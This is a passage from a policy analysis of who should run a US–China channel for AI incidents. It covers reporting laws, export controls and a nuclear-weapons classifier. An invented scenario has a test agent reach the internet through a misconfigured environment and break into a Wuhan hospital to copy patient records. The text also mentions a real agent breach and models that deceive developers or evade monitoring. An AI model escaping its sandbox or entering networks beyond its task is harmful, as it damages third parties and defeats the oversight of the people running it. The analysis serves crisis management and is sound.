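Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier, partly because tests for weapons or hacking skills contain specialist knowledge of those subjects. Testers also try to get the best possible performance from a model, and their techniques can improve a product. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. A good test also gives anyone seeking a dangerous capability a score to aim for.

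These areas are broad, and the exceptions that Bucknall and colleagues mention suggest that the risk of sharing depends more on the subject than on the kind of work. Tests for false or biased content reveal nothing about weapons. General software for running tests carries little risk, although it counts as infrastructure. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation for later research, which is a real gap because the topics that are safest to share may be the least useful in an emergency.

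The protocols include standards for AI incidents, with a common definition and rules on which facts to share with whom. This is encouraging because the September agreement lacks such a definition. But someone would still have to report each incident, and an honest account of its cause may contain the same specialist knowledge as a test. Each government would also be tempted to prefer a definition that mostly covers the other's accidents, and Bucknall and colleagues note that states have used standard-setting to advance their own interests before.

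One of their examples, the Open Skies Treaty, shows how a form could still help. The treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. A form with a few fixed items would limit what an incident report reveals in the same way.

### Passing on a safeguard without the secret behind it

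Rivals have shared safeguards before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

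American nuclear officials and Anthropic have since done something similar with AI, though within one country. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to find out whether Claude could help people develop nuclear weapons. Its experts first tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

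After a year of testing, the agency drew up a list of signs that a conversation was about building a weapon rather than, say, nuclear medicine. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones.

Checking the classifier was harder because the agency could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic took some example prompts from the agency, generated hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The agency compared these with the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. In a preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and none of the harmless ones. With real users, it wrongly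 flagged some conversations about Middle East news, but a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless.

The United States and China could copy the procedure. Both have nuclear weapons experts who could write their own lists, so neither would need the other's. They could exchange advice on how to write a list that developers are allowed to see and how to test a classifier with invented prompts. Sharing the list itself would be riskier, since anyone who obtained it could word questions to avoid the signs it describes. A company can run a classifier on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, a limit that matters especially in China.

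The work took more than a year, which is too long for an emergency. But the two governments could prepare warnings in a similar way by having security officials approve certain wordings in advance. A duty officer could then send an approved sentence at night without waiting for someone to declassify it.

### What companies must report

The owner of a channel can pass on only what it knows, and until 2026 American developers could mostly keep AI accidents secret. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect that January, requires a developer of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

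New York's rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. They have the same 24-hour rule, but for other critical incidents they allow only 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states require a reporting form with the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. These items would suit the incident channel because a developer can complete them without explaining a method of attack.

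The weakness is the high threshold for what counts as a critical incident. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

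OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. If it had, the 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the Australians sooner. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell them.

China's rules require the victim of a cybersecurity incident to report it. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to everyone who operates a network in China, including foreign companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). They cover only fairly large incidents, such as one involving the personal information of more than a million citizens. Operators have one hour to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure and four hours to report most others. According to CBL Translations' English version, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the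 report must include the damage, a preliminary view of the cause, and leads such as possible attackers and the flaws they used. The operator must also submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

The Chinese rules don't mention AI, but they would cover a runaway agent that did enough damage to a Chinese network, regardless of how it got there. Because the rules define an incident partly by its effect on the country, society and economy, a Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American hospital's network might conclude that it had nothing to report.

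The Chinese government will probably hear from Chinese victims sooner than the US government hears from American developers. If an American AI agent broke into a large Chinese health agency, the Chinese government could know within hours, while the US government might not find out for two weeks, if ever. This is another reason to let the injured side start the conversation by asking "Is this yours?"

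### What the law would hold back

Officials who receive these reports are not free to send them abroad. California may pass them to the federal government, but must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York may send them to "other governmental entities". Neither law mentions foreign governments, so in practice a report would reach Beijing only if federal officials obtained and forwarded it.

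The federal Trade Secrets Act also limits what those officials can share, by making it a crime for government employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work unless the law authorizes it. A company's training methods or safety system details could easily qualify as trade secrets, but the bare fact that an agent escaped probably would not. A company may release its own secrets, but it would hesitate, because the law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. The simplest remedy would be for developers to agree in advance on which facts the government may pass on in an emergency.

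American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so explaining to a Chinese official how a model got past its safeguards could require a licence. The rules generally exempt published information, which is a practical reason to begin the regular review with published cases.

China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone in China gives data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. The State Secrets Law can cover science and technology, and it is so broad that an engineer may not know whether an incident is secret until someone in authority decides. The incident reporting rules leave cases that involve national security secrets to separate guidelines. These rules would be a serious obstacle for a Chinese company or professor, but a much smaller one for a ministry, because leaders who want to send a warning can approve it.

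### The dispute over Mythos

The argument over Anthropic's Mythos is about access to the model itself, the riskiest thing to share. Elmgren and Koh report that Mythos has caused significant concern among Chinese experts on AI risk, but Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

The company had good reason to refuse, because someone who can use a model to find flaws can also use it to exploit them. But its refusal left Chinese defenders dependent on fixes that others chose to make. If testers with access find a flaw in software that both countries use, the software's maker can send the fix to customers everywhere, but nobody has to look for flaws in software that only Chinese companies use.

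The June export control order went much further than Anthropic had. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The stated fear was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026, citing Reuters). Anthropic argued that it had to switch both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

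Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick extended export control laws, which had governed transfers of sensitive technology, to the mere use of a model. If a Mythos agent had escaped into a Chinese network during those 18 days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have used the model to work out what had happened, even though some of them might have been the best people to explain it to Chinese colleagues. The Commerce Department could also have blocked an explanation that a Treasury official had promised Beijing.

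MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to leave access to American models, export controls and open-source policy out of their talks. That is sensible for a new dialogue, since an argument over access could take up every meeting. Chinese officials will probably still ask about the model that worries them most. The Americans could answer with test scores like those CAISI has published, which show how capable a model is without giving anyone access to it.

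### Ship manoeuvres and model behaviour

Naval officers had an easier task at the INCSEA reviews because they could discuss which ship had turned, how close an aircraft had come and what a captain should have done without describing how their ships worked. Weinel had told his delegation to take no interest in secrets, and they could easily obey. The nearest AI equivalent would be to describe only what an agent did to other people's computers, such as which networks it entered, and how someone stopped it.

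This would work for some conversations, although a developer's account, unlike a naval officer's, may be the first the other side hears of the incident. A model's conduct is also harder to separate from its design. A ship's turn reveals very little about the ship's design, but news that an agent has escaped from an isolated test shows some of what the model can do.

The comparison with US–Soviet military encounters is weakest after a complaint, because the response is harder to verify. When the US Navy changed how its fighters pulled alongside Soviet bombers, the Soviet crews could see the difference from their cockpits. If OpenAI told Chinese officials that it had retrained an agent to stay out of other people's systems, they could only take its word or ask to test the agent. Testing would require access to the model, which the US government is unlikely to allow. Bucknall and colleagues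 describe audits whose reported results outsiders can verify, which would help if researchers can make them work for large models.

### Whom each obstacle hurts most

Dual-use knowledge is the bigger obstacle for the safety institutes and the armed forces. An evaluator's main advantage over a Treasury official is knowing how to test a model and why it failed, which is among the hardest knowledge to share with a rival. CAISI's staff could still judge whether a Chinese answer made sense, but they would often have to withhold their reasons.

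Military officers have an additional problem, because their own cyber units look for flaws to attack. A Chinese institute that warned the Pentagon about an unpatched flaw could not be sure whether the Americans would repair it or use it, and an American institute would have the same doubt about the PLA. The armed forces are better placed to discuss uncrewed ships and aircraft, where they can limit the talks to visible conduct, as the navies did.

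Commercial secrecy constrains the companies most, since almost every useful detail would also help the competitor receiving it. It is also awkward for Treasury, which could use a Chinese company's failure as leverage in trade talks, and for CAISI, which publishes comparisons of American and Chinese models. Academies hold few commercial secrets and can discuss published work fairly freely, but Chinese scholars would need permission to go beyond it.

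The dual-use problem affects political officials least because they don't know the dangerous details. Bessent and He could tell each other that something had happened, what damage it had done and what kind of model was involved, without revealing how to carry out an attack. But they would struggle to answer follow-up questions for the same reason.

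## Whether one body should own the channel or several should divide it

One reason to divide the channel among all the candidates is that each can do something the others can't. Whether dividing it would work depends on what the channel is for, and American specialists disagree about that.

### What the talks are for

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice. They take the idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons and tells the other how. MacCarthy and Schonander see a precedent in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to control the decision to use the weapons, so their governments only had to negotiate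 when and where to say so.

At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan gave examples of what the two sides could discuss, China Daily reported. These included how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and how to build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that a model can't escape. Evaluators are the obvious choice to run such an exchange. Their lack of authority would hardly matter, because neither side would be promising anything.

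According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Paul Triolo has a crisis mechanism in mind and thinks the two governments could agree on red lines for hacking with AI, biological dangers, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and their use by outsiders such as criminals. Each government would need someone who can tell the other at any hour that it has crossed a red line, which points to senior officials backed by a permanent watch office. Because the red lines cover subjects as different as pathogens and drones, whoever owned the mechanism would also need help from several agencies.

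Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Only the leaders' own negotiators could make such a bargain, and technical agencies would have to verify it. Asia Society considers the State Department's arms control bureau the natural place for this work, but doubts that an arms control approach suits a technology with so much money at stake. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is also doubtful. He told the Brookings audience that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

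The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the two countries can't reach an effective agreement while China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear reprisal for breaking its word, and that nobody could verify an agreement if they did. McGuire also suspects that Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

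Other sceptics think talking could itself do harm. After the Beijing summit in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, favours talks and crisis channels but warns against letting finance ministries negotiate binding commitments that look like summit deliverables. This is a direct objection to having Treasury own the channel. Sceptics who accept any channel should prefer one run by an office that can only pass messages, because it would have no secrets to lose and no power to make concessions.

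AI Safety in China summarises the views of one Chinese specialist, who wants cooperation to include incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined. CAISI would need to be careful about this, since it already publishes its own assessments of Chinese models.

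The two leaders approved both a dialogue and an incident channel in September. The dialogue resembles what MacCarthy and Schonander want, while the channel is closer to Triolo's crisis mechanism but lacks agreed red lines. One body therefore doesn't have to own both. It would help if the people who answer calls on the channel also attended some of the dialogue's meetings, because otherwise they would never meet their counterparts in person.

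### One owner or several layers

INCSEA is the best argument for a single owner. The same two navies handled each complaint from the first protest to the annual review, so it was always clear who was responsible. A body that owns the whole channel also has a reason to defend it, as the US Navy did when the defense secretary interfered in 1985.

The argument for dividing the channel is that no single body has what the navies had. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one to two years. Expert bodies would discuss how to evaluate models, and national security officials and diplomats would supervise. The two governments would add narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. In the most optimistic version, the governments would go on to address loss of control and self-improving AI systems.

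*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, proposes a similar arrangement. A coordinating group would supervise subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Together, these bodies would also write shared definitions, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards.

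In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh describe a compromise for the emergency line. One office would run the American end, with a director from the State Department and a deputy director from CAISI. China's foreign ministry and cyberspace regulator would run the other end together, or the regulator might lead. Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because they think political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military ones. Their model is an office that has handled sensitive messages since the Cold War.

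### Offices built to pass messages

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center opened in the State Department in April 1988, with a counterpart in Moscow. Foreign service officers, civil servants and technicians staff it around the clock. They send and receive notices that arms control agreements require, such as advance word of a major exercise. They used encrypted fax at first, and have used encrypted email and a chat line since 1995. By 2016 the centre handled 14 treaties and agreements and exchanged information with more than 55 governments and international organisations, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016).

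The American centre belongs to diplomats and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defence. They would be a poor match as owners of a channel, but this matters much less for an office that only relays messages. Its staff need to be on duty and know whom to call next, and they don't need to judge a ship's manoeuvre or an AI model's behaviour.

National cyber response teams are the other bodies of this kind. They help organisations deal with break-ins and pass technical warnings to each other, such as the internet addresses an intruder is using. In June 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use both. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links, which amounted to a small layered channel:

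- The response teams would regularly exchange signs of malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory.
- The risk reduction centres would carry formal questions about cyber incidents of national concern.
- In a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure voice line.

The best-documented use of the risk reduction centres came in 2016. On 31 October, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration sent Moscow a message through them about hacking aimed at state election systems, according to CyberScoop. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side. Only three had any substance. After their first message, the Americans sent technical details. The Russians denied any connection and said they too had been victims of some of the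 same activity.

Susan Rice, then the national security adviser, saw this as an answer to the frequent Russian complaint that Washington was not using standard official channels, not as an escalation. It was less successful as a warning. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, thought the hacking had diminished, but the committee found that days before the election, Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 deceptive emails to election officials in Florida.

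A better line would not have changed that, because the hacking was deliberate. The exchange does show that a relay can carry questions and answers while two governments are accusing each other of serious wrongdoing, though by then the centres had been passing routine messages for 28 years. The message also did not stay private for long. In December, anonymous American officials described it to NBC News, and one called it "muddled".

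China does not regularly exchange such notices with the United States. The two countries had discussed giving each other regular notice of missile tests, yet China reportedly gave Washington little notice of a submarine-launched test on 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). When the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. If that dialogue led to a Chinese risk reduction centre, the AI channel could use the centre's overnight staff.

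### The cybercrime hotline of 2015

The United States and China have already tried something close to an AI incident channel. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised a hotline for problems that arose in responding to cybercrime. Ownership was divided from the start. The American attorney general and homeland security secretary chaired the first meeting that December with Guo Shengkun, a Chinese state councillor. Officials from the State Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies also attended, and the Chinese delegation drew on seven bodies, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The two sides decided to work out the hotline's scope, goals and procedures before the next meeting.

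By the June 2016 meeting, the two countries had set up temporary email addresses, according to Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. In December they welcomed the hotline's launch and promised to review its use routinely, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). There is no public sign that anyone used it after that. The hotline launched about fifteen months after the presidents promised it. At the same pace, the AI channel would open around the end of 2027.

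The hotline should have had a better chance of working than an AI line, because police in the two countries had already worked on cases together. *Prospects for U.S.-China Cybercrime Cooperation* (Cheng, 2017) describes two of them. In one, the FBI worked with China's Ministry of Public Security on websites that broke into email accounts for a fee. In the other, a Chinese tip led to the conviction of a New York man whose websites offered child pornography. Cheng, a former federal prosecutor who had handled the first case, still called progress "at best, incremental". Formal requests for evidence took too long for crimes in which investigators must preserve and trace data quickly, and officers could phone each other directly only after they had got to know each other.

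### An invented incident

This incident is invented, though its details resemble real ones. An American AI company is testing an agent's ability to find and repair flaws in hospital software. Someone has set up the test environment incorrectly, so the agent can reach the internet. It finds a large hospital in Wuhan that runs the same software and mistakes it for part of the test. It gets in with a stolen staff password and starts copying patient records. The appointment system slows down.

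It is 2 a.m. on Tuesday in Wuhan and 1 p.m. on Monday in Washington. The hospital's engineers see an intruder using a rented computer in the United States. They don't know that the intruder is an AI agent, and the company hasn't noticed anything.

Ownership of the channel would not change who first learned of the incident or who could stop the agent. The hospital would know first, and Chinese authorities would hear within hours because the hospital holds the records of more than a million people. The company could end the agent's process once it knew. The firm that rents out the computer could shut it down, and the hospital could disconnect its network, though this would disrupt patients' care. No official in either government could stop the agent directly.

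Beijing could also check much the same things in each case. It would see whether the intrusion stopped at the time the Americans gave. It could ask the company to list the accounts the agent had used, and compare the list with the hospital's own logs. A match would show that the company really had the agent's records, but it wouldn't rule out the involvement of an intelligence agency or show that the company had repaired its test environment.

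If the trade teams owned the channel, the regulator or the police would have to inform He Lifeng's office, which would ask Bessent whether the intruder was American. Bessent's staff would then have to find out, probably by asking CAISI, CISA and the NSA. That could take the rest of the day. Once he had an answer, Bessent could assure He Lifeng, with whom he was negotiating tariffs, that the US government had not ordered the intrusion. That assurance would be more valuable than any other candidate could give.

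CAISI would probably find the company faster, because it has testing agreements with most of the leading developers and knows their staff. But Shanghai AI Laboratory would have to ask CAISI first. The laboratory might not hear about a break-in at a hospital, and would need permission before mentioning it to an American. CAISI would give the clearest answer, since it could explain how the agent had mistaken a real hospital for a test, but it could not vouch for the NSA.

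The military route is slow as well as alarming. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice before a call, so the two sides could not speak until Thursday. The Pentagon could eventually say that none of its own units was responsible, which would help if Beijing believed it. A scientist in Wuhan could write to one in California sooner, but neither would have the logs or the authority to speak for anyone else.

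A line between companies could be the fastest channel, because the right engineer could stop the agent within minutes of recognizing it. But it could also be useless, because the hospital doesn't know that the intruder is an agent, let alone whose it is. A Chinese company would have to ask every American developer in turn, describing the hospital's security failure to each, and none of them could speak for the US government.

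The two kinds of message-passing office, watch centres and response teams, would do better at the start. If Beijing sent a written question to a watch centre in the State Department, a duty officer could acknowledge it within minutes and forward it to CAISI and CISA. China's response team could instead send CISA the address of the rented computer, and CISA would ask the firm that owns the machine to contact its customer or shut the machine down. This second route works even if nobody realises that AI is involved, which is an advantage in the first hour, but somebody else would later have to explain what the agent had been doing.

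### The same incident from China

Now suppose the company is Chinese and the hospital is in Ohio. The hospital would probably call a security firm and the FBI, and both would first suspect Chinese state hackers. The Chinese company might never report the incident at home, because China's rules focus on harm to China. American officials could easily know more about the intrusion than anyone in Beijing.

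Once the right Chinese official knows, however, that official may have more power than any American one. The cyberspace regulator decides which AI services may operate in China, and a company is unlikely to refuse its order to stop an agent. The difficulty is reaching the regulator. A message from the State Department would go to the foreign ministry, which can't make other bodies investigate. He Lifeng doesn't command the regulator either, but he could press it with more chance of success. China's response team already works with the regulator, so a message from CISA might reach it most directly. This also supports the version of Elmgren and Koh's plan in which the regulator leads on the Chinese side.

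Some possible owners of the channel would handle this case worse. The PLA would be an obvious suspect, so its denial would carry little weight. Shanghai AI Laboratory may know the company's engineers but has no right to demand their logs. An American developer that wanted to help would have to consult its export control lawyers before discussing the agent with a Chinese rival.

Washington could make the same checks as Beijing, and if the company later released the model's weights, CAISI could also try to reproduce the behaviour. But if a stranger were using released weights to run the agent on rented machines, the Chinese developer could not switch it off. If He truthfully said that nobody in China controlled the agent, Washington might not believe him.

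### The same incident during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose the American agent enters the hospital in Wuhan a few days after a senior American politician has visited Taiwan. Chinese officials might take the intrusion for preparation for war. American officials would badly want to explain, but their Chinese counterparts might not respond.

According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Beijing suspended talks on law enforcement and climate as well as military talks after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Civilian ownership therefore offers less protection than Elmgren and Koh suggest, and a police-run line would have been among the first to close. Even the hotline between leaders in Beijing and Washington has failed, with calls going unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

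Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, reports that the Defense Telephone Link apparently helped in 2020. When the PLA feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. But the PLA wanted that reassurance. During a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing may want to send a message by not answering.

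The direction of the message probably matters more than which body owns the channel. If the victim is a Chinese hospital, Beijing has something to gain by asking Washington about the incident. If the victim is an American hospital, Washington needs an answer that Beijing can withhold, and the FBI would probably take silence as a sign of guilt. When an American developer discovers its own mistake, Washington should send a complete notice that needs no reply, including when the AI agent stopped and which accounts it used. A watch centre is well suited to sending such notices, because Chinese officials can read them without agreeing to a conversation.

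| Owner | American agent in Wuhan | Chinese agent in Ohio | During a Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury and He's team | He asks Bessent; slow search for the company, then a strong assurance | Bessent asks He, who can press the regulator | Depends on whether both leaders protect economic talks |
| Safety institutes | A Chinese institute asks CAISI, if it knows and has permission; CAISI finds the company quickly | CAISI asks an institute that can't demand logs | Chinese staff would probably need fresh permission |
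| Armed forces | The PLA asks the Pentagon; a call could take 48 hours to arrange | The PLA would be a suspect | The line stayed dormant in 2022 |
| Academies | Scientists write to each other; neither has the logs | The same | May continue, but too slow for an emergency |
| Companies | A Chinese company must guess which American one to ask; the right one stops the agent at once | An American company asks, after consulting lawyers | Chinese companies would hesitate to answer |
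| Risk reduction centres | Beijing's question reaches the State Department in minutes; others must act | The question may stop at the foreign ministry | Can deliver a notice without a reply |
| Cyber response teams | China's team asks CISA, which traces the rented computer | CISA asks a team that works with the regulator | Beijing might suspend contact, as it did with the police |

These judgements are about an invented case, and a different accident would change some of them. For instance, the military line would look much better if the agent had sabotaged a Chinese warship's navigation.

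### Where a divided channel loses time

No owner does well in every column, which supports Asia Society's expectation of layers. In the Wuhan case the response teams could get the agent stopped, the watch centre could keep a written line open, CAISI could explain the fault, and Bessent could speak for the president. But each handover takes time. A question that went from the hospital to the regulator, the foreign ministry, the State Department, CAISI and finally the company would change hands five times, and the answer would change hands five more times on the way back. At half an hour per handover, Beijing would wait five hours for a one-sentence answer from the company's engineers.

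A worse danger is that each office thinks another is dealing with the question. The State Department's duty officer forwards it to CAISI and CISA and goes back to other work. CAISI assumes CISA is calling the company, because this is a break-in, and CISA assumes CAISI is, because an AI model is involved. Neither calls, though neither has refused to help. OpenAI's message about the Medicare breach sat in an Australian inbox for a day and a half, even though far fewer offices were involved.

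Agencies also protect their own interests. After the 2016 election, when American officials were deciding how to punish Russia for hacking, the State Department worried about losing diplomats in Moscow, and the Pentagon and the NSA worried about revealing their cyber methods. Rice told the Senate committee that agencies were happy to see "somebody else's rice bowl broken" but guarded their own. Agencies would probably do the same if they had to admit an American AI accident to China. The regulator of the company involved would worry about liability, intelligence agencies about secrets, and Treasury about the next round of tariffs.

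Dividing the channel among several bodies might help it survive a crisis, because Beijing could close the military part and leave the rest open, though in 2022 it closed several kinds of talks at once. A body that runs only a small part of the channel also has little reason to defend it. If a Treasury secretary postponed an AI review that six agencies shared, it isn't clear which of them would object.

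Several agencies can share the work if one office on each side is responsible for each case. That office would open the case, keep it until the other side agreed to close it, and have the right to an answer from every other agency by a set hour. Elmgren and Koh's office could work this way if the president gave it that right, which the risk reduction centre has never needed for passing on notices. The Chinese office would need both the regulator's authority over companies and the foreign ministry's permission to talk to Americans. In the Wuhan case, the American office would telephone the company itself on Monday afternoon and still be responsible for the case on Thursday, when Beijing asked why a test agent had been able to reach the internet.
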